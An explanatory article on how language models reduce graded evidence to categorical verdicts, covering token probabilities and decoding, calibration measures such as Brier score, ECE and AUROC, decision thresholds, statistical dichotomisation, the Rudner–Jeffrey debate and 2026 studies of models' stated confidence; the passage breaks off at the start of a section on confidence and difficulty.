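# How language models turn graded evidence into categorical verdicts

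## How a graded assessment becomes a verdict

People now use large language models, which are programs that generate text one small piece at a time, to check claims, grade essays, compare candidates and recommend actions. The evidence in these tasks tends to be mixed, but the model often answers with a single label. A *graded assessment* is a judgement that can vary by degree, such as a probability or a severity. A *categorical verdict* is an answer from a short list of options, such as "True" or the name of a winner. *Discretization* is the mapping of many possible degrees onto a few reported values.

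Suppose a model reads a few trials on whether a supplement shortens colds. Some found an effect and others found none, and together they make the claim about 60% likely. A user asks whether the claim is true, and the model answers "True". The user can't tell from that answer whether the evidence makes the claim 60% likely or 99% likely.

When the evidence supports a probability of 60%, that figure can be lost at three points. First, the model's assessment may already be too extreme, say 98%, before it answers. Second, the assessment may be near 60%, but the model may state it more coarsely or firmly. Third, the format may allow only "True" and "False", or the software that reads the answer may keep only the top option. The user sees the same word in every case, but the remedy depends on where the loss occurred.

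In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a panel of three language models judged the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, using evidence from a fact-checking benchmark. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. The panel answered "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.96, although "conflicting" was also a permitted answer. "Refutes" is arguably the better short answer, and Xu had no independent check on the benchmark's "conflicting" labels, so the study's error rates measure disagreement with the benchmark.

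### From token probabilities to a label

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token, called *token probabilities*, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that these probabilities are enough to classify a text. One writes a prompt that ends just before the label, then chooses "positive" or "negative" according to which is more probable as the next token.

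In the supplement case, let the logits for "True" and "False" be 1.2 and 0.8, and ignore all other tokens. Softmax gives "True" a probability of about 0.60, which still expresses a degree of support. That degree is lost in the next step, decoding, when the system picks one token to output. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token, so a hundred runs produce a hundred "True"s. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about sixty of the hundred runs produce "True" and the rest "False". The split across runs reflects the probabilities, but a user who runs the model once sees only one word. Lowering the temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax, brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of "True" rises to 69%, and at 0.1 to 98%.

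Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, separate out a further step: ordinary software parses the generated text into an action, such as a refund or an escalation to a human. That software can keep the degrees if it has access to the token probabilities. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, do this for yes/no questions by adding up every token that means yes and every token that means no:

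p(YES) = P(yes tokens) / [P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens)]

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45, "yes" 0.09 and "No" 0.36, the two yes answers' share of the total is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.60. Gulati and Wunder call the bare yes/no answer a "one-bit degradation" of this number.

*Verbalized confidence* is confidence that the model writes out, such as "60%" or "fairly likely". Anyone with a chat window can obtain it, since it doesn't require access to token probabilities. But the "60%" is generated text, and it need not match the token probability of the answer.

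### Three points of loss

Some assessments are extreme from the start. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, prompted models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and read off the token probabilities. Many models that had gone through instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, consistently put nearly all the probability on one letter. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were largely an exception. Among models that write out long reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out, while gpt-oss and Magistral did not. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) recovered the exact probability of the losing verdict in 153 judgements by two models and found a median of one in ten billion, so the extreme values are not just an artefact of software that cuts off small numbers.

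A near-certain verdict token is weaker evidence when the model has reasoned in writing first, because the token mostly copies a conclusion the model has already written. In 279 such responses from gpt-oss-120b, Xu found that the verdict word had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. These responses included 57 in which the model took a side on a claim that the benchmark labeled "conflicting". *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that handle images, where the probability of the final answer rose during the written reasoning at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

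Xu's study also has the clearest evidence that information is lost between a model's assessment and its report. Xu had four newer models judge the benchmark claims, then showed them the same evidence in a fresh conversation and asked only whether it contained material support and material refutation, with a quotation required for each. Two of the models passed validity checks that Xu had fixed in advance. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict on 29 of the 44 "conflicting" claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. On claims where they had rightly taken a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively.

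The second question points the model towards the conflict, which may have played no part in the original verdict. In a further test, which partly answers this objection, the models had to list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. About two thirds of the one-sided verdicts that these two models gave on "conflicting" claims followed a list that included opposing evidence.

Loss through the answer format is easier to demonstrate. A strict *forced choice* always loses the gradation, because it requires one option and offers no tie, "depends" or abstention. When Xu's panel could answer only "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information", it took a side on 88.7% of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. With "conflicting" added, the figure fell to 18.7%. The new option does not account for the whole drop, because the longer prompt also explained when to use the label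 and gave three worked examples. With a prompt that only named the four labels, the four newer models still took a side on 59% to 64% of the claims.

The software that reads a model's output can also distort the verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied *model judges*, language models that grade or compare the outputs of other models. To save time, some evaluation software reads the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token. Three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and on those pairs the software tended to pick whichever response came first. Swapping the order of the two responses flipped 89.7% of those readings, compared with 47.5% when the software let the judge finish. Software can also add certainty that the model's output lacks. *MoVa* (2025), a system that labels texts for moral values, gives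 a label a probability of 1.0 whenever the opposite label is missing from the twenty most likely tokens.

### Coarseness and overconfidence

Reporting a 60% probability as "True" loses detail, but it isn't necessarily overconfident. *Overconfidence* is stated or implied confidence higher than the rate at which the answers are right, and it can occur on any scale, however fine. Over a hundred claims like the one about the supplement, "True" would be right about sixty times. A reader who takes "True" to mean "more likely than not" therefore holds no false belief, but a reader who takes it to mean 95% likely believes the claims are more reliable than they are.

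*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims given 70% turn out true. People can achieve this in some settings. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American forecasting programmes that weather forecasters can state probabilities reliably. Language models often fall short. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions but was right on 79% of those.

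| | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| **Coarse report** | A forecaster uses only 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, and it rains on about 70% of the days given 70% | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Dai and Wang's test gives "100" on most questions and is right on 79% of them |
| **Fine report** | A forecaster says 62% on some days and 67% on others, and it rains at those rates | A forecaster says 97.3% and is right 70% of the time; many instruction-tuned models in Müller and colleagues' test have token probabilities with many decimals, nearly all close to 0 or 1 |

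The 97.3% is *false precision*, a report finer or firmer than the evidence behind it supports. More decimal places would not help that forecaster. The five-value forecaster cannot report 62% however well calibrated it is, and whether that matters depends on the decision at hand.

### Three measures

A useful confidence signal needs both calibration and *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Three measures recur in this research, and they capture different mixtures of calibration and discrimination.

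The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so a perfect score is 0. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the claim is true and 0.36 if it is false. If 60% of such claims are true, the average is 0.24. A forecaster who instead gives every claim a probability of 1 scores 0 on the true ones and 1 on the false ones, for an average of 0.40. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the verbalized confidence of 15 leading models, and the best two scored 0.103. Scores on different question sets are hard to compare, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse on claims whose probability is near 50%.

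*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on fifty answers and gets 35 right, then states 60% on another fifty and gets 30 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.10. ECE does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a signed measure, mean confidence minus accuracy. In this example it is 75% minus 65%, or 10 points of overconfidence.

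Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model can get a perfect ECE of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, even though that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) measures only how confidence ranks right answers against wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers have confidences of 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 80% and 50%, the right answer ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Lowering all four confidences by 40 points would leave the AUROC unchanged, so it cannot detect overconfidence.

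The same set of answers can score badly on one measure and fairly well on another. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its chance of resolving each. On the 87 that survived an audit, the mean forecast was 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. Its ECE was 0.513, which equals the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate because confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin. However, its AUROC was 0.714. The model resolved 23.5% of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, against 7.1% of the others. A mathematician could have used the forecasts to choose where to start, but not to estimate how many conjectures the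 model would resolve. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of which rested on shared arguments. The model had also kept only conjectures that it rated at 50% or higher.

Confidence signals with similar expected calibration error (ECE) can also differ in resolution, which is how much accuracy varies across confidence levels. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three signals whose ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, were statistically indistinguishable. One of them, based on the model's behaviour, had more than twice the resolution of verbalized confidence.

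### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish how much an ideal decision-maker loses from a coarse report, but not how often real models incur that loss. Measurements of confidence show how far stated numbers differ from outcomes, mostly on questions with a known answer, but not at which of the three points the error arises. Format experiments hold the evidence fixed and change the answer options, so they are better at identifying a cause, provided the instructions stay the same, which they did not in Xu's comparison of three options with four. Studies of a model's internal activity can reveal information that the verdict leaves out. Gulati and Wunder trained a detector on such activity, and it found more of the wrong answers than p(YES) did when reviewers could check only 5% of the output, but they could not tell whether it had detected actual correctness or the judge's own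 opinion of the answer. Training studies can show that a change in training alters confidence, but the result may not hold for models trained differently. Only experiments with people show whether a probability leads to different decisions than a verdict does, and their results hold most securely for the tasks, wording and participants they used.

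## What theory says is lost, and when a verdict is right

The Brier score gives a way to calculate what a wrong report costs. Suppose a claim has probability p of being true and a model reports q. The score is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) reflects the uncertainty of the claim itself, which no report can reduce. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for reporting the wrong number.

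If a claim has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21. If the model answers "True" and the reader treats this as a probability of 1, the expected squared error rises by 0.09, to 0.30. Rounding a probability of 0.72 to 0.70 adds only 0.0004 to an unavoidable 0.2016. The jump from 0.7 to 1 is 15 times as large as the rounding error, and its penalty is 225 times as large because penalties grow with the square of the change.

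The same identity separates the loss due to coarseness from the loss due to overconfidence. If the probabilities of many claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1, exact reports score 0.167 on average, and rounding to the nearest ten points adds less than 0.001. If the model says only "True" or "False", the loss depends on how the reader interprets those words. A reader who takes "True" to mean 75%, the average for claims above 50%, and "False" to mean 25% will score 0.188. A reader who takes both words as certainties will score 0.250. Only a quarter of that second reader's extra loss comes from the two-word vocabulary, and the rest comes from treating the words as certainties. Real forecasts are not spread so evenly, so the loss in practice has to be measured by coarsening actual forecasts.

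The Brier score also does not depend on what people use the number for. Rounding a 1% risk of a fatal drug reaction down to zero worsens the expected score by only 0.0001, but it may change what a patient should do.

### The decision threshold

Let B be the benefit of acting on a claim when it is true, and C the cost of acting on it when it is false, both compared with doing nothing. Acting then has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when

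p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which acting is better than not acting.

The supplement discussed earlier has a 60% chance of shortening colds. For one user, an effective course is four times as good as a useless one is bad. That user's threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so the user should take the supplement. Another user has a medical condition that makes a useless course nine times as bad as an effective one is good. This user's threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, so this user should not take it. Both users have the same evidence and agree on the probability, but the answer "True" suits only the first. Software that outputs the more probable of "True" and "False" in effect sets the threshold at 50%, which is correct only when B and C are equal.

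*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) calculates a risk threshold for ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It puts the share of patients who die or suffer severe complications at 95% for an undetected cancer, 15% for a detected one and 5% for an unneeded operation on a benign tumour. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces this share by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

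Applying these costs to ADNEX's error rates gives the following results for 1,000 women, of whom 410 have cancer:

| Threshold | Cancers missed | Benign tumours flagged | Total errors | Deaths or severe complications due to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | 18 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 | 44 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 | 82 |

The 31% threshold makes the fewest errors but does more than twice as much harm as the 6% threshold, because an error count gives a missed cancer and an unneeded operation the same weight. The harm assigned to each kind of error is a rough estimate, and different estimates would move the best threshold.

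Wynants and colleagues use the case to reject three common beliefs. The first is that risk groups are generally more useful than continuous estimates. Everyone in a group gets the same label, and two patients with nearly equal risks may get different treatment because they fall on either side of a cut. The second is that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data alone. The best threshold also depends on the treatment and the setting. Invasive surgery calls for a higher threshold than a scan, and where waiting lists are long, a false alarm also delays care for someone else. The third is that the threshold is part of the model. In 2013 American heart associations lowered the accepted thresholds for preventing cardiovascular disease, and a later guideline from another American body raised its threshold. A model that reports risks can be used under either guideline.

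The formula assumes that p is calibrated. If the supplement's true probability is 60% but an overconfident model reports 98%, the user with the 90% threshold will take it and be worse off on average.

### Combining verdicts

Losses that seem tolerable in one answer can grow when people count or combine many answers. Suppose a hundred tumours each have a 30% risk of being malignant. A model that labels a tumour "malignant" only when the risk exceeds 50% will label none of them malignant, though 30 are expected to be. The errors do not cancel out, because every error is a missed malignancy. Adding up the probabilities gives the correct expected count, even if the cases are not independent.

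A related problem arises when a conclusion depends on a chain of reasoning. Suppose the chain has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A model that answers "yes" at each step and carries the "yes" forward will endorse a conclusion that is probably false. Each step would need a probability of about 87% for the conclusion to reach even 50%. The reverse happens with risks. If a project faces five independent dangers at 30% each, a checklist might show "no" for all five, but the chance that at least one occurs is 83%.

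The chance that all five steps are right depends on how their errors are related. It could be as high as 80% if the steps tend to be right or wrong together, and zero if their errors never coincide. Keeping the probabilities is therefore not enough to guarantee a correct answer, but it lets a reader adjust for dependence between the steps, which isn't possible when each step is recorded only as "yes".

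A verdict is also hard to update. Suppose a new trial finds no effect, and this result is four times as likely if the supplement is useless as if it works. By Bayes' rule, a reader who was 60% confident that it works should drop to 27%, while one who was 99% confident should drop only to 96%. A reader who was told only "True" has no probability to start from, so they can't tell whether the trial should change their mind.

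### What statisticians say about cutting scales

Statisticians have long warned against *dichotomising* continuous variables, which means splitting them into two groups, such as ages under 50 and over 50. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer* calls the practice "an extreme form of rounding" and puts the loss at a third of the data. Lamb and White (2015), in *Categorisation of built environment characteristics*, cite the same figure for a normally distributed variable split at its median.

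A variable that follows a bell curve has a correlation of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with a version of itself split into high and low at the median. When the effect under study is weak, the split multiplies the effective sample size by the square of that correlation, about 0.64. A study of 1,000 people then has about the same statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect, as a study of 640 that keeps the original values.

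Mild rounding loses much less statistical power than splitting a variable into two groups at its median. Becher, Sauerbrei and Becher (2026), in *Loss of power by degree of heaping in covariables*, simulated studies in which a risk factor was slightly higher among people with a disease. They rounded the risk factor more and more coarsely, using 100,000 simulated data sets for each setting. In one setting, the factor had a standard deviation of 10 and each group had 500 people. The average p-value, which is lower when the evidence against "no effect" is stronger, was 0.025 with exact values and 0.026 after rounding to the nearest 5. It rose to 0.031 after rounding to the nearest 10 and to 0.071 after a median split. Across the settings, the median split reduced the effective sample size to around 70% of the original.

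The loss can be larger in real data. Becher and colleagues also reanalysed a study of 181 stroke patients and 221 controls, all of whom had smoked and drunk alcohol. When they used exact amounts of alcohol, the p-value for its association with stroke was 0.049. Splitting alcohol at the median raised the p-value to 0.841 and cut the estimated effect by about three quarters. The top half averaged 557 litres against a median of 115, so the split grouped moderate drinkers with very heavy ones. The original result was borderline, but an analyst who saw only the two groups would have found almost no sign of an association.

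Cutting a scale into categories also makes studies harder to combine. Lamb and White drew two samples of 500 from a survey of women in Melbourne and divided each into thirds by the number of supermarkets near home. The cuts fell in different places, so pooling the samples produced five groups instead of three and could not recover the pattern in the full data, whereas pooling the continuous results recovered it well. The choice of cut can also affect the finding. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* warns of this in Alzheimer's trials that count the patients who "responded".

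These warnings have had limited effect. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* (Ma, Dhiman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 118 studies published in July 2020 and found that 67 had categorised continuous predictors, with 40 of those 67 splitting them into two groups.

The one-third figure applies to measurements that researchers cut into categories before analysing them, so it does not describe the loss to a person who reads a single verdict. It is more relevant when someone uses many verdicts in a further calculation, such as averaging a model judge's single scores.

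### Rudner and Jeffrey

The decision threshold makes precise an older argument about whether scientists can keep their values out of their conclusions. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand high confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much lower confidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Accepting a hypothesis therefore requires a value judgement. Following a convention such as the 5% significance level doesn't avoid that judgement, because the convention also fixes how much risk of error to tolerate.

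Institutions make such judgements openly. *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and on courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Conclusions not intended as decisions can have similar consequences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which machine-learning models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable could make policy less effective, and wrongly concluding that they are predictable could waste public money on algorithms that do not work.

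Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting hypotheses would require value judgements but denied that scientists should accept them at all. Suppose a test makes it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The probability could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so neither accepting nor rejecting the hypothesis would serve both. The strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both the probability and let each decide, or else make a separate decision for each use.

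This seems right as a criticism of all-purpose verdicts. The threshold formula implies that no single verdict can suit users whose thresholds lie on both sides of p. The problem is acute for a language model that gives the same answer to thousands of strangers, because they are likely to have very different things at stake.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 60% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 60%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that the view lacked a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and that it did not resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.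 Jeffrey thought such difficulties might be fatal to the probabilistic view, but that they would not vindicate the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

Rudner is right that producing a number takes judgement, because someone has to decide which studies to count and when to stop looking for more. But accepting a probability and accepting a verdict carry very different risks. A user with threshold t who takes the wrong action loses |p − t| × (B + C) on average. If a reported probability is off by five points, it can mislead only users whose thresholds lie between the reported and correct values, and they lose at most 0.05 × (B + C) on average. If the probability is 60% and users take "True" as a certainty, the verdict misleads everyone with a threshold above 60%, and they lose up to 0.40 × (B + C) on average.

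A more serious difficulty is that values can affect the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes Douglas's study of experiments that exposed rats to dioxins. Experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous, and someone had to choose how to extrapolate from high doses to realistic ones. Any later risk estimate would depend on those choices. Gregor Betz has argued that scientists can largely avoid value judgements by stating their uncertainty carefully, but the encyclopedia notes that this does not address judgements made earlier in the research. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but maintains that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise governments must make value judgements.

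Jeffrey's proposal can survive this in a weaker form. A probability influenced by values can still be useful to both the physician and the veterinarian because, unlike a verdict, it lets them weigh the consequences of their own decisions. The report can also be a range instead of a single number. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points to methods from economics for planning when the data narrow a quantity only to a range, without having to accept one hypothesis and reject the rest. If the evidence on the supplement supported only "between 50% and 70%", the users with thresholds of 20% and 90% would still know what to do. A user with a threshold of 60% would need a further rule, such as choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey considered that rule too pessimistic for general use, though sensible in some situations.

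### When a verdict is enough

Someone eventually has to turn even a carefully reported probability into a choice, because most actions do not come in degrees. A surgeon, for example, either operates or does not. Jeffrey gives the example of skating on a frozen lake. People can bet on whether the ice will hold at odds that match their confidence, but a skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way".

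In *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, Sengupta and Panda (2026) use this to argue that medical AI should focus less on accurate numbers and more on sound choices. The best action changes only when the probability crosses the threshold, so a better estimate does not help a patient whose risk stays on the same side. Clinicians also have little time. They often check a few signs in a fixed order and stop at the first decisive one, and a "red flag" leads to escalation however reassuring the other findings are. Such rules are easy to teach, carry out, audit and defend. A hospital can check whether staff escalated every patient with a red flag, but would struggle to check whether they gave a 17% risk the right weight. Wynants and colleagues, who otherwise favour continuous estimates, agree that risk groups tied to recommendations help in emergencies, when there is little time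 to deliberate.

Sengupta and Panda also argue that when the inputs to a fine calculation are crude, a small change in the estimates can reverse the recommendation. Patients rate their pain on scales whose steps may not be equal, and they often form their preferences while discussing them. This warning against false precision is fair, but when only a small error in p causes the reversal, it matters little, because the two actions have almost the same expected value near the threshold. The argument is stronger when B and C are very uncertain, because then nobody knows where the threshold lies.

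Simple categories may also be the best that sparse data can support. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* (Vîrtosu, Crișan and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 870 heart patients, only 16 of whom had caught an infection in hospital. Sixteen cases were too few to estimate reliable weights for four risk factors, so the researchers gave each patient one point per factor, using cut-offs chosen in advance. They did not validate the score as a predictor. The score runs from 0 to 4, so the yes/no inputs still produce a graded result.

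For a single decision, a verdict loses nothing important if the probability is above every plausible user's threshold or below all of them. In the ovarian cancer example, Wynants and colleagues suggest 1% as a cautious lower limit for the threshold and say that the upper limit rarely exceeds 50% in severe illness. A woman with a 70% risk is above that whole range, so "refer for surgery" is sound advice with or without the number. For a woman with a 30% risk, whether the same advice is right depends on how many unnecessary operations are acceptable to detect one cancer.

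A verdict can also be right when the adviser knows what the user stands to gain or lose. If the user with the 90% threshold explains their medical condition, "don't take it" is a better answer than "60%" because it saves them the calculation. An adviser who doesn't know the stakes can still give a recommendation by stating the condition it depends on. At 60%, under the threshold formula, the user should take the supplement if the loss from a useless course would be less than one and a half times the gain from an effective one.

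## Measurements of the confidence models state

A user who knows their own threshold still needs a probability to compare with it. The simplest way to get one from a language model is to ask for it, and several studies from 2026 tested how reliable the answers are. The models in these studies gave only a few of the available values, and the values they gave on hard questions were usually too high.

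### A few round numbers

Dai and Wang tested six models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K; and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available confidence values. A model's three most common values made up between 78.2% (Llama 4 Maverick) and 92.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of its reports. The most common value was 90 for the two Llama 4 models, 95 for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B, and 100 for Qwen3-30B and Gemini. Every model was overconfident at its most common value. GPT-5.2, for example, was right on 85% of the questions where its stated confidence was 95.

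The overconfidence raises the expected Brier score far more than the rounding does. Rounding a calibrated forecast to the nearest five points adds at most 0.0006 to the score, whereas stating 100% confidence and being right 79% of the time, as Gemini did, adds 0.044.

*Entropy* measures how widely a model's reports are spread. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the values, where p is the share of reports with that value. Entropy is 0 bits if the reports are all 95, 1 bit if they are split evenly between 90 and 95, and 6.66 bits if they are spread evenly over all 101 values. Dai and Wang report entropies from 0.95 bits for Gemini to 1.88 for Maverick.

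Small models' stated confidences cluster even more tightly. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a preregistered test of seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher, and two models never stated a confidence below 50. The AUROCs ranged from 0.53, barely above chance, to 0.68.

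### What coarse numbers can still convey

A few distinct confidence values can carry a good deal of information if the model gives the higher ones much more often to right answers than to wrong ones. For example, a model that outputs only "90" or "60", and outputs "90" for 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, has an AUROC of 0.85. Dai and Wang report AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88, which would mean that their models' coarse confidence values ranked answers fairly well.

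Two of those figures are inconsistent with the paper's other results. Gemini was right on 78% of all questions. It reported a confidence of 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those, so it must have been right in about 76% of the others. A confidence of 100 therefore barely separated right answers from wrong ones. About 65% of Gemini's wrong answers carried this maximum confidence, and a right answer can at best tie with those, so its AUROC cannot be much above 0.6. The paper gives 0.79. For Qwen3-30B, the limit is about 0.7 and the paper gives 0.74.

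Gemini's reported shares also imply an entropy of at least 1.16 bits, not the reported 0.95. For all six models, the gap between the confidence value a model states most often and its accuracy at that value is exactly four points larger on GSM8K than on MMLU, and exactly four points larger on TruthfulQA than on GSM8K. Independent measurements would rarely produce such a regular pattern. Other studies support the clustering, but the paper's finer comparisons need replication.

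Those comparisons rest mainly on a ratio from psychology called *metacognitive efficiency*. In a typical experiment, a participant decides whether a faint signal was present and then rates their confidence. d′ measures, in standard deviations, how well the decisions separate trials with a signal from trials without one. If the participant says "present" on 84% of trials with a signal and 50% of trials without one, the matching points on a bell curve are 1.0 and 0, and d′ is the difference, 1.0. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the participant's confidence ratings. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains that a ratio of 1 means confidence captures all the information behind the decisions, and a lower ratio means some of it is lost.

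Dai and Wang report efficiencies from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. They also observe that models with lower entropy tend to be less efficient. The rank correlation between entropy and efficiency is 0.66, but with only six models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in six. GPT-5.2 has the highest efficiency but the third-highest entropy.

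It is also doubtful that the ratio measures efficiency here. Four-option questions and free-form arithmetic do not involve a choice between two alternatives, so Dai and Wang calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from how often right and wrong answers receive high confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that because both quantities then depend on the same counts, their ratio no longer shows how well confidence reflects the information behind an answer. Cacioli used the ratio in an earlier version of that paper but later replaced it. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) favours the framework where the task allows it, but notes that recent work has challenged the belief that the ratio is independent of accuracy and of a general tendency to report high confidence.

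### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then changed the scale but kept the same questions. With a seventh model added, average efficiency was 0.70 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.77 on 0 to 10, 0.82 on 0 to 20, 0.77 on 0 to 50 and 0.76 on 0 to 100. Every model did better on 0–20 than on 0–100. Accuracy hardly changed, so the scale did not make the questions easier or harder. GPT-5.2's advantage on the 0–20 scale was 0.03 at each of three temperatures and with each of three prompt wordings.

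Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered efficiency for all six models. GPT-5.2 fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B from 0.62 to 0.43. The models' reports stayed near the top of the new range instead of spreading across it, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3.1% of the scale.

Models also favored round numbers on scales that offered few of them. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 possible values are multiples of five, yet these values made up 58% to 68% of the reports. Up to 21% of a model's reports fell clearly outside the range. Entropy rose and efficiency fell for every model on this scale, so a wider spread of numbers does not by itself make confidence more informative.

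Part of these differences may come from the way Dai and Wang score confidence. They count a report as "high" if it is above a cutoff at 90% of the scale's range, and repeat the analysis with a cutoff at 95%. The 90% cutoff is 90 on a 0–100 scale but 96 on a 60–100 scale, so a model that reports 95 on both moves from high to low confidence. On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top value counts as high.

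The expected calibration error, which does not use this cut, was also lower on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale, by 0.02 to 0.04 for each of the six main models. But the error depends on the choice of bins. With bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's error on MMLU was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With bins that each held the same number of answers, it was 0.051 and 0.048. For Maverick, the same change of bins shrank the 0–20 scale's advantage from 0.033 to 0.003. A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but the evidence that it makes a model's confidence more informative is weak.

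### Confidence and difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* is a preregistered comparison of 11 models on six sets of questions. Five were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time.

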